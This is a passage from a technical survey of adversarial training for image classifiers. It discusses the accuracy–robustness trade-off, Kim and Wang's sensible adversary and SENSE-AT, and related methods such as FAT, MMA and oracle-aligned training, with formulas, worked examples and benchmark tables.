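The figure of 2.3 points is probably too favourable, because the ordinary network had none of the extra images. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's survey, which has a different design, reaches 99.50%. The ten most robust models on the leaderboard average 93.65%, which is 5.85 points lower. The average natural accuracy of robust models rose from 84.56% for those published in 2020 to 93.16% for those from 2023, then fell to 91.42% for those from 2024.

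Data and network size have usually grown together, but one of Bartoldson and colleagues' results helps to separate their effects. They used the same amount of training computation as the previous record holder, but trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and used the computation this saved to train on more images. The smaller network had a natural accuracy of 93.11% and beat the larger network's robust accuracy by about a percentage point. The larger network evidently had more parameters than it needed and too little training data.

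Larger datasets and models still help. According to a formula fitted for artificial images as good as real ones, increasing the number of images from 5 million to 100 million lowers the loss by about 0.14, and increasing the number of parameters from 6 million to 316 million lowers it by about 0.10. This loss combines errors on unaltered and attacked images, so it doesn't show how much natural accuracy improves. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also reports that adding artificial images, up to 50 million, remains important on CIFAR-10. Natural and robust accuracy both rise further when the classifier also learns from the internal representations of an image generator.

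Other benchmarks fit the same pattern. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but spreads them over ten times as many classes, and its average gap in Bunzel's survey is 17.47 points. For L2 attacks with a limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the average gap is 3.50 points, and the most robust model, with 95.51% natural accuracy, is slightly more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. That counterpart is a smaller network of related design, so the true gap may not have fully closed.

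A shortage of data therefore looks like the largest cause of the gap on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and network size matters less once the network is large. Discarded features could account for some of the rest. Measuring their share would require training the same network design with and without adversarial training, on the same increasingly large sets of images, to see whether the gap levels off above zero.

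## The sensible adversary, which may not cross the best decision boundary

When an attacker moves an input into another class, training still gives it the original label, so more data and larger networks can't help. In *Robust sensible adversarial learning of deep neural networks*, Kim and Wang use a sensible adversary, which may still alter an input by up to ε but may not move it across the decision boundary of the Bayes classifier.

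### The definition and the theorem

Write B for the Bayes classifier. For an input x with label y, the sensible adversary may pick any altered input from the set

$$A(x,y)=\begin{cases}\{x' : \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon,\;\; B(x')=y\} & \text{if } B(x)=y,\\ \{x\} & \text{if } B(x)\ne y.\end{cases}$$

The second line means that the attacker leaves alone any input that the Bayes classifier already gets wrong. The sensible risk of a classifier f is the share of inputs on which this attacker can make f give a wrong answer:

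$$R_s(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x,y)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x')\ne y\}\Big].$$

Kim and Wang proved that the Bayes classifier minimizes this risk, for any number of classes. The proof can be very short. The attacker always has the option of changing nothing, so the sensible risk of f is at least its natural error R(f). No classifier has a lower natural error than B. And the attacker can't turn any of B's correct answers into a mistake, because the definition rules out every alteration that would do so. Therefore

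$$R_s(B)=R(B)\le R(f)\le R_s(f).$$

This follows from the definition and the fact that B has the lowest natural error. The argument doesn't depend on the norm, the data or ε, so it holds both at 8/255 and at a limit that lets the attacker turn any image into any other. Chowdhury and Urner propose a separate limit for each input that stops at the Bayes boundary. They acknowledge that the Bayes classifier's robust loss then equals its ordinary loss by definition.

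The theorem does show that the goal is consistent, since minimizing the sensible risk would not require giving up any natural accuracy. The sensible risk also counts natural errors, unlike the adversarial risk of Suggala and colleagues. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that gives every image the same label therefore has a sensible risk of 90%, while its adversarial risk under their definition is zero.

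The theorem doesn't need the exemption for inputs that B gets wrong, because B errs on those whatever the attacker does, but the exemption matters for training. If someone mislabels a photograph of a cat as a dog, training against a full attack would teach the network to answer "dog" everywhere within ε of that photograph. With the exemption, the wrong label applies only to the photograph itself.

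The theorem also assumes that the class of available models contains the Bayes classifier. If it doesn't, there may still be a trade-off between natural accuracy and robustness, as there is for the linear classifiers in Kim and Wang's Three Clusters example.

### Choosing among Bayes classifiers

When the data leave gaps between classes, there may be many Bayes classifiers, and each minimizes the sensible risk that uses it as B. This includes even the fragile one that Suggala and colleagues described, which an attacker can fool on at least 95% of inputs. Its sensible risk is zero when it is used as B, because every successful attack on it crosses B's boundary, which the definition forbids. The definition is therefore useful only if B draws a reasonable boundary through the gaps.

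Worst-case training at a very small ε makes this choice automatically. Morris and colleagues describe earlier work showing that adversarial training amounts to minimizing the natural error plus a penalty related to the length of the decision boundary. As ε shrinks to zero, the best robust classifiers approach the Bayes classifier with the shortest boundary.

In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) explicitly choose an attacker with no fixed ε. It may move an input x to any point that is closer to x than to the region of the other class. Their ideal classifier, like Chowdhury and Urner's, is the Bayes classifier that labels each point in a gap by the nearest region with data. They prove that this classifier withstands all these attacks with no loss of natural accuracy, and that no classifier can do so if the attacker can reach additional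 points from every input.

Unlike the sensible-risk theorem, this work includes learning methods that provably approach the ideal. One, the nearest-neighbour method, gives a new input the majority label of the k closest training examples. If k grows with the number of examples n but stays much smaller than n, this method approaches the Bayes classifier on ordinary inputs. It approaches the robust ideal only if k grows faster than the logarithm of n, because the classifier has to be right throughout a region instead of at a typical point. Kernel classifiers, which give nearby examples more weight, also approach the robust ideal under certain conditions, but some methods that divide the space into cells do not.

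These guarantees are for unlimited data, and coming close to them may take an unrealistic amount. Chowdhury and Urner proved a similar result for a method that copies each training example to random points around it, within half the distance to the nearest example of another class. Their theorem gives a sufficient number of examples, which includes the factor 3ᵈ, where d is the number of input values. For MNIST, with 784 pixels, that factor alone is about 10³⁷⁴. Far fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that.

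### The two-strip example

Kim and Wang illustrate the difference between the adversaries with two classes that fill neighbouring vertical strips. The right-hand class contains 70% of the data, and ε is 0.1. We assume that each strip is 0.5 wide, that its data is spread evenly, and that the Bayes boundary between the strips is at 0.

The Bayes classifier labels every unaltered point correctly. A worst-case adversary can push any point within 0.1 of the boundary across it. These points make up 20% of the data, with 14% on the right of the boundary and 6% on the left, so robust accuracy is 80%. Moving the boundary 0.01 to the left protects 1.4% of the data, all from the right-hand class, and exposes only another 0.6%, all from the left-hand class. Worst-case training therefore keeps moving the boundary left until it reaches −0.1, where the adversary can no longer push any right-hand point across.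 The table shows the accuracy of each possible boundary without an attack and under the two adversaries.

| Boundary | Natural accuracy | Worst-case adversary | Sensible adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| −0.01 | 99.4 | 80.8 | 93.4 |
| −0.05 | 97 | 84 | 91 |
| −0.1 | 94 | 88 | 88 |
| −0.15 | 91 | 85 | 85 |

Training against the worst-case adversary lowers natural accuracy by six points and raises robust accuracy by eight. The boundary moves because one class is more common, and this shift protects that class but harms the smaller one.

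If the classes were equally common, every boundary from −0.1 to 0.1 would have 80% robust accuracy, while natural accuracy would range from 90% at either end to 100% in the middle. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives other examples of equally robust classifiers with different natural accuracies, and suggests that choosing carefully among them could reduce the trade-off. In such cases, a designer could avoid the loss of natural accuracy without restricting the attacker. With a 70:30 split, the best boundary depends on the adversary, so the designer has to choose between them.

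Real attackers don't have to be sensible. If they make the worst-case change to a share q of the inputs, overall accuracy is 100 − 20q percent with the boundary at 0 and 94 − 6q percent with the boundary at −0.1. The boundary at 0 is better until q reaches about 43%. This calculation counts the original label as correct for every altered input, as a designer would want for a defaced road sign. A designer who wants the classifier to label what an altered input has become would prefer the Bayes boundary at any q.

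Chowdhury and Urner proved that the best worst-case classifier loses no more natural accuracy than the share of the data that lies within ε of the Bayes boundary. In the two-strip example, that share is 20%, and the actual loss is 6 points. If the strips were more than 0.2 apart, with the boundary halfway between them, the share would be zero and the two adversaries would have the same choices.

Kim and Wang themselves argue that label changes can't explain the loss of natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. If so, an adversary that knew the true boundary would be almost the same as the worst-case adversary on that dataset. Any large improvement in natural accuracy would have to come from how their algorithm approximates the boundary, not from the theorem.

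The last column of the table also shows a weakness in the definition. A boundary 0.01 from the Bayes boundary loses 6.6 points under the sensible adversary, but only 0.6 on unaltered inputs. The attacker can move any left-hand point within 0.11 of the Bayes boundary into the gap between the two boundaries, where the Bayes label is still correct and the classifier is wrong. However small the gap, the attacker can move at least 6% of the data into it. A classifier can therefore be very close to the Bayes classifier and still have a much higher sensible risk.

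The regions that Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri use avoid this jump. When the strips touch, a point may move at most halfway to the other class, so a point 0.1 from the boundary can't get closer than 0.05. A boundary misplaced by 0.01 then fails on only 1.2% of the data.

### How the algorithm works without the true boundary

Kim and Wang's training algorithm, SENSE-AT, uses the current model in place of the unknown Bayes classifier. The designer chooses a threshold c between 0 and 1. SENSE-AT runs PGD as usual and, after each step, checks the probability the model assigns to the correct class. If that probability drops below c, the attack stops and the model trains on the image from the previous step.

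For example, let c be 0.5, and suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the unaltered image. The first step of PGD lowers it to 0.8, the second to 0.6 and the third to 0.45. Because this is below the threshold, the program discards the third step and trains on the image from the second, where the cross-entropy loss is 0.51. Ordinary adversarial training would run every step and train on an image with a loss of at least about 0.80, assuming the later steps don't lower the loss again.

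The threshold differs slightly from the model's decision boundary. In a ten-class problem, a probability of 0.45 for the true class may still be the highest of the ten, so the model's prediction is still correct. A true-class probability above 0.5 guarantees a correct prediction, and one below 0.1 guarantees a wrong one. In between, the prediction depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes.

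The threshold divides each batch of training inputs into three groups. The examples in the table use c = 0.5.

| Group | Probability of the correct class | Image used in training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Below c before any attack | The original | 0.3, loss 1.20 |
| Partly attacked | Drops below c during the attack | The last one before the drop | 0.6, loss 0.51 |
| Fully attacked | Stays at or above c throughout | The final one | 0.85, loss 0.16 |

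In the definition, the untouched group corresponds to the inputs that the Bayes classifier gets wrong. In practice, it also contains ordinary images that the model hasn't learned yet. A ten-class network with random parameters gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so if training starts there with c at 0.5, nearly every image begins in this group. The network then learns to recognize unaltered images first, and the attacks become longer as its probabilities rise. This resembles Addepalli and colleagues' gradual increase in ε, but each image has its own schedule. Wang and colleagues found that weaker perturbations near the boundary hardly affect robust accuracy, which gives some support to this approach.

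### Two truncated losses

The effect of the threshold is easier to see in the loss. Let ℓ(x) be the loss on the original image, ℓ_adv(x) the highest loss that the full attack finds, and τ = −ln c the loss at the threshold. If PGD takes very small steps, so that a stopped attack ends almost exactly at the threshold, the training loss for an input is

$$\min\{\ell_{\mathrm{adv}}(x),\,\tau\}\;+\;\max\{\ell(x)-\tau,\,0\}.$$

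The first part is the adversarial loss, capped at τ. The second is the amount, if any, by which the natural loss exceeds τ. For an untouched input, the first part equals τ and the second adds the rest of the natural loss, so the total is ℓ(x). For the other two groups, the second part is zero.

With c near 1, τ is close to 0, so only the natural loss remains and the model trains on unaltered images. With c near 0, τ is very large, so the first part becomes the whole adversarial loss and the second disappears, which is ordinary adversarial training. Changing the threshold therefore moves the method between natural and adversarial training, much as changing the weight β does in TRADES. Kim and Wang found that their results were not sensitive to c, but this can only hold over a middle range of values, since the two extremes give very different models.

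The cut-off makes attacked images add much less to the loss than they do in ordinary adversarial training. If a full attack lowers the probability of the correct class to 0.01, ordinary adversarial training gives that image a loss of 4.6. With c at 0.5, SENSE-AT gives it a loss of at most 0.69. The loss on an unaltered image has no such limit, so one confident mistake there can add more to the loss than several successful attacks.

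A literal cut-off would also stop the model from learning from a partly attacked image, because a constant loss has no gradient. The program avoids this by training on the image from before the drop as it would on an ordinary image, which raises the probability of the correct class there. The next attack on the same image may then get further before it reaches the threshold.

### A model that limits its own attacker

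The problem with this procedure is that the strength of the attack depends on the model being trained. When the model is easy to fool, the attack stops early, so the training images are only slightly altered where the model is weakest. The boundary that the attack may not cross also moves with every update, whereas the Bayes classifier in the definition is fixed.

Kim and Wang reply that a model can't reach a low loss this way, since low loss requires withstanding the full attack. With c at 0.5 and small steps, an attack that stops early leaves a loss of nearly 0.69. To reach a loss of 0.05 on an input, the model has to give the correct class a probability of 0.95 even after the last step of PGD. Training therefore keeps pushing the model to withstand longer attacks.

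The reply is convincing only if the probability changes gradually from one step to the next. If it falls from 0.99 to 0.20 in a single step, the program goes back to the image with 0.99, where the loss is only 0.01, even though the next step fools the model. A network whose probabilities drop steeply can therefore have a low training loss but poor robustness. Shorter PGD steps reduce this risk but need more computation to cover the same distance. PGD can also miss the harmful alterations altogether, as it can in other settings. Croce and Hein tested an earlier sensible model on CIFAR-10 and measured 34.22% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 23 points below what Kim and Wang had reported.

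Even an attack that the model withstands in full may not be sensible. If the model's boundary lies beyond the true one, the attacker may move an image into another class while the model still gives the original class a high probability. The program then doesn't stop the attack, so it trains on the altered image with its old label. Whether training corrects such a mistake depends on how much natural errors count compared with successful attacks.

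In the two-strip example, we can calculate this balance for a steep classifier and an attack that stops exactly at the threshold. If the classifier's boundary is slightly to the left of 0, moving it another 0.01 to the left adds natural errors on 0.6% of the data and stops attacks from reaching the threshold on 1.4% of the data, on the right. The number of successful attacks on the left-hand class stays the same. The boundary therefore returns to 0 only if the loss from a natural error is more than 1.4/0.6, or about 2.3, times the loss from a successful attack. With c at 0.5, the loss from a successful attack is 0.69, so the loss from a natural error must exceed 1.62, which happens when the model gives the correct class a probability below 0.20.

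A confident classifier would usually meet this condition, since it assigns high probability to its wrong predictions. In that case SENSE-AT favours the Bayes boundary over the worst-case one, as Kim and Wang intended. But a lower c increases the loss from a successful attack, which makes the condition harder to meet. At c = 0.1, the model would have to assign the correct class a probability below about 0.5% on the natural examples it misclassifies. The theorem does not need this condition because it assumes the attacker knows the true boundary from the start.

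The theorem also uses the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. SENSE-AT has to use cross-entropy instead, because the 0-1 loss gives no useful gradient. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that SENSE-AT will find the Bayes classifier, even with unlimited data and a large enough network.

### Results on MNIST

On MNIST, Kim and Wang's model reached 99.51% natural accuracy and 91.74% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3, so it resisted most PGD attacks at the full limit even though its training attacker was restricted. This is the best evidence for their reply, because a model trained against an attacker that was merely stopped early would have done much worse.

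The figures don't show that a sensible adversary gives a better trade-off than a worst-case one. Croce and Hein list a TRADES model with 99.48% natural accuracy on MNIST, only 0.03 percentage points below the sensible model. Its published robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.3 was 95.60%. AutoAttack lowered that to 92.83%, still above the sensible model's score under PGD. The network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural accuracy of 98.53%, about one point lower, and a published robust accuracy of 89.62%. MNIST is also a poor test of the central claim, because good worst-case training hardly reduces natural accuracy there.

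The sensible model's true robust accuracy is probably lower than 91.74%, because PGD's upper bound seems to be loose on MNIST. Croce and Hein tested nine MNIST models, and Square Attack found a lower robust accuracy for every one than the original paper had reported. The full AutoAttack result was between one and seven points below the published figure for eight of the models, and the ninth fell from 64.25% to zero. The instructions Kim published with the *SENSE* training code cover the CIFAR-10 experiments, so anyone repeating these tests on the MNIST model might have to retrain it from the description.

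A high score at this limit also suggests that the algorithm let its attacker cross the boundary that people would draw. A classifier that agreed with people on every image could score at most about 74%, judging by the digits that Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues altered by hand. So either PGD missed many alterations that fool the sensible model, or the model keeps the original label on many digits that people would read differently. The second explanation is more likely, given how well other MNIST models hold up under AutoAttack. SENSE-AT does not stop the attacker from using such digits once the model has learned to give their original label a high probability.

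### Small networks

The method has a clearer advantage on small networks. Kim and Wang report that sensible training does not collapse even when the network has little capacity, whereas plain adversarial training made their very small MNIST network give every image the same label.

The truncated loss is a likely explanation. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 for every image always has a loss of 2.30. No attack can raise that loss, because the network ignores the image. If a small network can't get its average loss below 2.30 under the full attack, the best it can do in ordinary adversarial training is ignore the image.

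With c at 0.5, SENSE-AT would put all of the same network's inputs in the untouched group, since 0.1 is below the threshold. It would then train the network on unaltered digits, which the network can learn well. As the network learned them, the attacks would begin again, but each successfully attacked image would add a loss of at most 0.69. The network could keep its natural accuracy and resist as much of the attack as its size allowed. The cap also removes the very large losses on attacked points that probably kept the boundary moving back and forth in the Three Clusters example.

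In this explanation, the network avoids collapse because the program attacks it less when it is weak, whether or not the omitted attacks would have changed the true label. Avoiding collapse therefore doesn't require a sensible adversary as the theorem defines it. A designer who has to use a small network may welcome the reduced attacks, since a classifier with high natural accuracy and modest robustness is much more useful than one that gives every digit the same label.

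## Other ways of restricting the training adversary

SENSE-AT, Kim and Wang's training method, stops PGD before the probability of the correct class falls below a threshold. Other methods let the attack go slightly past the model's decision boundary, give each image its own ε, or change the label that the model learns for an altered image. A few adjust the boundary rather than the attack. Most of these methods depend on how easily the current model can be fooled, and only a few are meant to reflect what the altered image shows.

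### Stopping the attack just after it succeeds

In friendly adversarial training, or FAT, PGD stops soon after it has fooled the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, introduced the method (they are a different group from the one behind TRADES). It has a setting τ, the number of extra steps that the attack may take once the model is wrong. Before each step, the program checks the model's prediction on the current altered image:

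- If the prediction is correct, the program takes another PGD step.
- If it is wrong and τ is above zero, the program lowers τ by one and takes another step.
- If it is wrong and τ is zero, the program stops and trains the model on this image with its original label.

The attack also ends after a maximum number of steps, such as ten. If τ equals that maximum, FAT is the same as ordinary PGD training.

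Suppose successive attack steps lower the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.15, and the prediction first changes at 0.3. With τ = 0, FAT trains on the image at 0.3, where the loss is 1.20. With τ = 1, it trains on the image at 0.15, where the loss is 1.90. SENSE-AT with a threshold of 0.5 trains on the image at 0.6. The FAT examples lie slightly beyond the model's decision boundary, while the SENSE-AT example lies before it. If the attack never succeeds, both methods train on the result of the full attack.

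Zhang and colleagues justify stopping the attack early with an upper bound on the robust error. An image counts as an error if any allowed alteration makes the model misclassify it, however confident the wrong answer is. The loss at a mild successful alteration is therefore enough for a valid bound, and using the highest loss only loosens it. The bound also includes the loss on unaltered images. Plain FAT omits that term and trains only on the images its attack returns, so the bound fits the TRADES-based version of FAT better.

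Their practical reason for stopping early is that a full attack can mix images of one class with images of another. They trained an eight-layer network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the output of its seventh layer. After twenty steps of PGD, the two classes overlapped heavily, but with τ = 0 they stayed mostly apart. This separation is almost certain, because the attack with τ = 0 stops as soon as an image crosses into the other class. The overlap is also in the network's internal representation, so it doesn't show that a person would confuse the altered images.

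As τ grew, natural accuracy kept falling, while robust accuracy rose at first and levelled off around τ = 2. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend values from 0 to 3. The number of steps needed to fool the model increases during training, so the attacks become stronger without a schedule. Stopping early also saves computation. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for wide residual networks, with robust accuracy measured under twenty-step PGD at 8/255.

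| Training | Training ε | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 87.30 | 45.80 |
| FAT | 8/255 | 89.34 | 46.13 |
| FAT | 16/255 | 87.00 | 49.86 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 8/255 | 88.64 | 49.14 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 8/255 | 84.92 | 56.61 |
| TRADES with FAT | 8/255 | 86.60 | 55.98 |
| TRADES with FAT | 16/255 | 84.39 | 57.12 |

The PGD row repeats the 2017 result of Mądry and colleagues, an old baseline, so the comparison with TRADES is more informative. Lowering β from 6 to 1 raises natural accuracy by 3.7 points and lowers robust accuracy by 7.5, a loss of about two points for each point gained. At 8/255, adding FAT raises natural accuracy by 1.7 points and lowers robust accuracy by only 0.6. On these figures, FAT gives a better trade-off than lowering β. But Zhang and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that robustness need not compromise natural accuracy,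 since networks of this kind reach about 95% with ordinary training.

Addepalli and colleagues trained FAT on the smaller ResNet-18 and tested it with stronger attacks. The table compares FAT with PGD training from the same experiments.

| Method | Training ε | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12 | 48.58 | 15.77 | 26.47 |
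| FAT | 8/255 | 84.36 | 48.14 | 15.18 | 25.07 |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.21 | 26.73 | 32.25 |
| FAT | 16/255 | 75.27 | 47.34 | 22.93 | 29.47 |

At a training limit of 8/255, FAT gains 3.2 points of natural accuracy and loses less than half a point under AutoAttack. At 16/255, it gains more than ten points and is slightly more robust to attacks at 8/255, but it is 3.8 points less accurate under GAMA at 16/255. Stopping the attack early has the largest effect at the larger limit, where full attacks reduce natural accuracy the most.

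FAT's stopping rule, like SENSE-AT's, depends only on the model's state. The attack can end while the image still clearly shows its original class, or continue after people would name the image differently. At 16/255, where some CIFAR-10 images begin to change class, FAT therefore excludes these changes only where the model's prediction has already changed to match.

### Setting a limit for each image

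Instead of watching each step, a program can store a separate ε for every training image. The distance at which the true label changes varies between images, as Addepalli and colleagues note with a reference to work by Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman. In 2019 those three proposed instance adaptive adversarial training, or IAAT, which adjusts each stored limit by trial. Let εᵢ be the stored limit for image i and γ a small fixed amount. Each time the image comes up, the program chooses

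$$\varepsilon_i^{\text{new}}=\begin{cases}\varepsilon_i+\gamma & \text{if the model withstands PGD at }\varepsilon_i+\gamma,\\ \varepsilon_i & \text{if it withstands PGD only at }\varepsilon_i,\\ \varepsilon_i-\gamma & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

It then moves the stored limit only part of the way towards this value, so that one unusual result has little effect. Over time, the limit grows for images that the model classifies securely and shrinks for difficult ones.

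Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) measures the right limit directly. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) defines an image's margin as the length of the shortest perturbation that makes the model misclassify it. Ding and colleagues train the model to enlarge this margin for every correctly classified image until it reaches a cap, d_max. For images the model misclassifies without any attack, they lower the ordinary loss.

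Training can enlarge a margin by lowering the loss on the image produced by the shortest successful alteration. The correct class and a wrong class have equal scores on that image. Lowering the loss there puts the correct class ahead, so the image is no longer on the boundary and the shortest successful alteration becomes longer. Ding and colleagues proved that this works under fairly general conditions, including for the networks used in practice.

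Training at a fixed ε does not guarantee that an image's margin will grow. Suppose the margin is 3/255 and the training limit is 8/255. A training step can lower the highest loss within 8/255 while the boundary stays at 3/255 or even moves closer to the image. If ε is smaller than the margin, lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the margin, which is a reason to start with a small ε and increase it. In Ding and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a network trained with PGD at a fixed 24/255 scored 10.90% on unaltered images, about the same as guessing, while a network whose limit rose gradually to the same value scored 58.36%.

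Nobody can compute the shortest successful alteration exactly, so MMA approximates it. For each image that the model classifies correctly, the program takes these steps:

1. It runs PGD within the stored limit εᵢ, which starts at a small minimum value.
2. If the attack fails, the program extends the alteration in the same direction. If the attack succeeds, it shortens the alteration.
3. It repeatedly halves the range of possible lengths until it finds where the alteration just reaches the boundary.
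4. It stores that length as the new εᵢ.
5. If the length is below d_max, it trains on the altered image as well as the original, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Otherwise it uses only the original.

For example, if the stored limit is 5/255 and PGD fails there, the search might find the boundary at 9/255. The program then trains on the image at that distance and stores 9/255 as PGD's starting limit for the next time the image comes up.

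The smoothed loss that Ding and colleagues use in step 3 is zero exactly where the correct class has a probability of 0.5. MMA therefore trains at nearly the same point as SENSE-AT with a threshold of 0.5, but MMA searches for that point at any distance up to the cap, while SENSE-AT stays within a fixed ε.

The table gives Ding and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10. They counted an image as robust only if it withstood all 320 attacks, ten aimed at the model itself and 310 transferred from other models.

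| Training | ε or d_max | Natural accuracy | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 12.33 |
| PGD | 16/255 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 | 22.73 |
| MMA | 12/255 | 88.59 | 67.96 | 43.42 | 11.45 |
| MMA | 20/255 | 86.56 | 66.92 | 46.89 | 16.55 |
| MMA | 32/255 | 84.36 | 64.82 | 47.18 | 18.91 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 84.92 | 70.96 | 52.92 | 18.23 |

With the cap at 12/255, MMA seems to make the usual trade of robust accuracy for natural accuracy. Its natural accuracy is 3.5 points higher than that of PGD training at 8/255, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 3.1 points lower. With the cap at 20/255, MMA is more accurate than the same PGD model on unaltered images and at both 8/255 and 16/255, but 0.8 points less accurate at 4/255. Natural accuracy is also much less sensitive to MMA's cap than to the limit in PGD training. Raising the cap from 12/255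 to 32/255 lowers natural accuracy by 4.2 points, whereas doubling the PGD limit lowers it by 16.3 points.

TRADES scores higher than MMA with the largest cap, both on unaltered images and at perturbation sizes of 4/255 and 8/255, and only slightly lower at 16/255. Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES model instead of training it themselves, so differences other than the method may have helped it. They suggest that the two methods could be combined.

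MMA eases the attack on difficult images and also leaves fewer images with very small margins. Ding and colleagues measured the L2 margins of 500 training images at the end of training. Margins were below 0.05 for 37.8% of the images after PGD training with a fixed L2 limit of 2.5, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with a cap of 3. PGD training enlarged some margins beyond 2.5 but left many images almost unprotected. A limit that fits the model's current margin lets training make progress on those images too.

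But IAAT and MMA both use the current model to set their limits. Neither method checks whether an altered image still shows its original class, and if the model wrongly keeps the original label after the class has changed, that image gets a larger ε. Addepalli and colleagues found that many attacks at 32/255 change what people see, so MMA with that cap could train on images with the wrong label. Chowdhury and Urner's proposed limits are safer in this respect because they depend on labels supplied by people, not on the model's predictions.

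### Changing the target label

Addepalli and colleagues' method, oracle-aligned adversarial training, keeps large perturbations in training but changes what the model should predict on some of them. It aims to make the model resist alterations that preserve the label people would give, while letting its prediction shift on alterations that start to change that label. People can't label millions of attacked images during training, so the method generates two kinds of attack and assumes that one preserves people's label and the other starts to change it.

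The loss has the same general form as TRADES:

$$L=\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x')\,\|\,t\big).$$

CE is the cross-entropy on the original image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted class probabilities for the altered image x′ are from a target t, and is zero when the two are equal. TRADES always uses the prediction for the original image, f(x), as the target. Oracle-aligned training does the same until ε reaches 12/255, then alternates between two kinds of training step.

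In one kind of attack, the attacker maximizes the classification loss minus λ times the LPIPS distance (a perceptual distance computed from a neural network's activations) between the original and altered images. This penalty discourages alterations that make the image look like another class, so the target remains f(x).

In the other kind, the attacker maximizes the classification loss alone and may use a limit at least as large as 16/255. Call the result x̂. The program shrinks this alteration to the current ε to get the training image x′, and sets the target to a mixture of two predictions:

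$$t=\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)f(\hat{x}).$$

Suppose that for a picture of a frog, the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to frog and 0.05 to deer. For the strongly attacked version, it assigns 0.20 to frog and 0.70 to deer. With α = 0.8, the target for the training image is 0.76 for frog and 0.18 for deer. The model is still trained to classify the picture as a frog, but with less confidence than before.

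The mixture rarely changes which class is most probable, so it softens wrong labels more often than it corrects them. At α = 0.8, the original class remains the most probable whenever its lead on the unaltered image is more than 25 percentage points, whatever the model predicts on the strongly attacked version. If an attack makes a frog look clearly like a deer, the most probable class in the target will usually still be "frog".

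In the last quarter of training, the schedule for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 raises the limit ε and the weights β and λ while lowering α.

| Part of training | ε | β | λ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4/255 | 1.5 | not used | not used |
| Middle half | 4/255 to 12/255 | 1.5 | not used | not used |
| Last quarter | 12/255 to 16/255 | 1.5 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 0.8 |

The resulting model has 80.24% natural accuracy. It scores 50.88% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and 22.73% under GAMA and 31.16% under Square Attack at 16/255. AWP, the TRADES variant that also perturbs the network's parameters, has 80.47% natural accuracy when trained at 8/255, and scores 49.87%, 19.66% and 28.51% in the same tests. Oracle-aligned training is about one point more robust at the smaller limit and about three points more robust at the larger one, with almost the same natural accuracy. On a larger network,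 WideResNet-34-10, it raises AutoAttack accuracy from 56.17% to 58.04% at 8/255 and from 23.11% to 26.57% at 16/255.

Much of this improvement comes from other parts of the method, such as the gradual increase in ε. Addepalli and colleagues also trained versions without the LPIPS penalty, the mixed target or both, so their results show what the restriction itself adds.

| LPIPS penalty | Mixed target | Natural accuracy | GAMA, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
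|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 77.16 | 50.49 | 24.93 | 32.01 |
| No | Yes | 78.47 | 50.60 | 24.05 | 31.37 |
| Yes | No | 79.29 | 50.60 | 23.65 | 31.23 |
| Yes | Yes | 80.24 | 51.40 | 22.73 | 31.16 |

Together the two changes add 3.1 points of natural accuracy and 0.9 points of robustness at 8/255, but they reduce accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 by 2.2 points. Some loss under GAMA is intended, because GAMA follows the gradients of a robust model and can produce images that actually look like another class. But accuracy also falls by 0.9 points under Square Attack, which Addepalli and colleagues use because they expect its alterations to preserve the true label. The restriction therefore seems to lose a little robustness that a designer would want to keep.

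Oracle-aligned training tries to follow the true label more directly than the other methods in this section, but it still uses the model in place of human judgment. The prediction f(x̂) comes from the network under training, and LPIPS uses a running average of the same network. Addepalli and colleagues chose this after finding that AlexNet, which Laidlaw and colleagues had used for LPIPS, failed to distinguish attacks that preserve the label from attacks that change it. They mainly argue that attacks on a robust model tend to look like the new class, so its prediction is a reasonable guide to what people see. Gaziv and colleagues' experiments with people give this some support at large perturbation sizes, but also show that a robust network fails well before people do.

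Addepalli and colleagues also prove that some value of λ makes the LPIPS attack preserve the true label. This guarantee is weak, because with a large enough penalty the best attack leaves the image almost unchanged. The proof doesn't show that λ = 1 preserves the label.

Image contrast provides better evidence. In the paper's examples, attacks at larger limits change the apparent class of low-contrast images but not of high-contrast ones, where the outlines remain clear. Oracle-aligned training also has its largest advantage over AWP on high-contrast test images, where most alterations should preserve the label. We would expect this pattern if the method worked as intended, though only human labels for the attacked images could confirm that it does.

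### Reducing excess margin

Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) aims to reduce excess margin. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, who proposed it, argue that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary farther from some images than robustness at ε requires. The extra margin can include images from other classes, which lowers natural accuracy.

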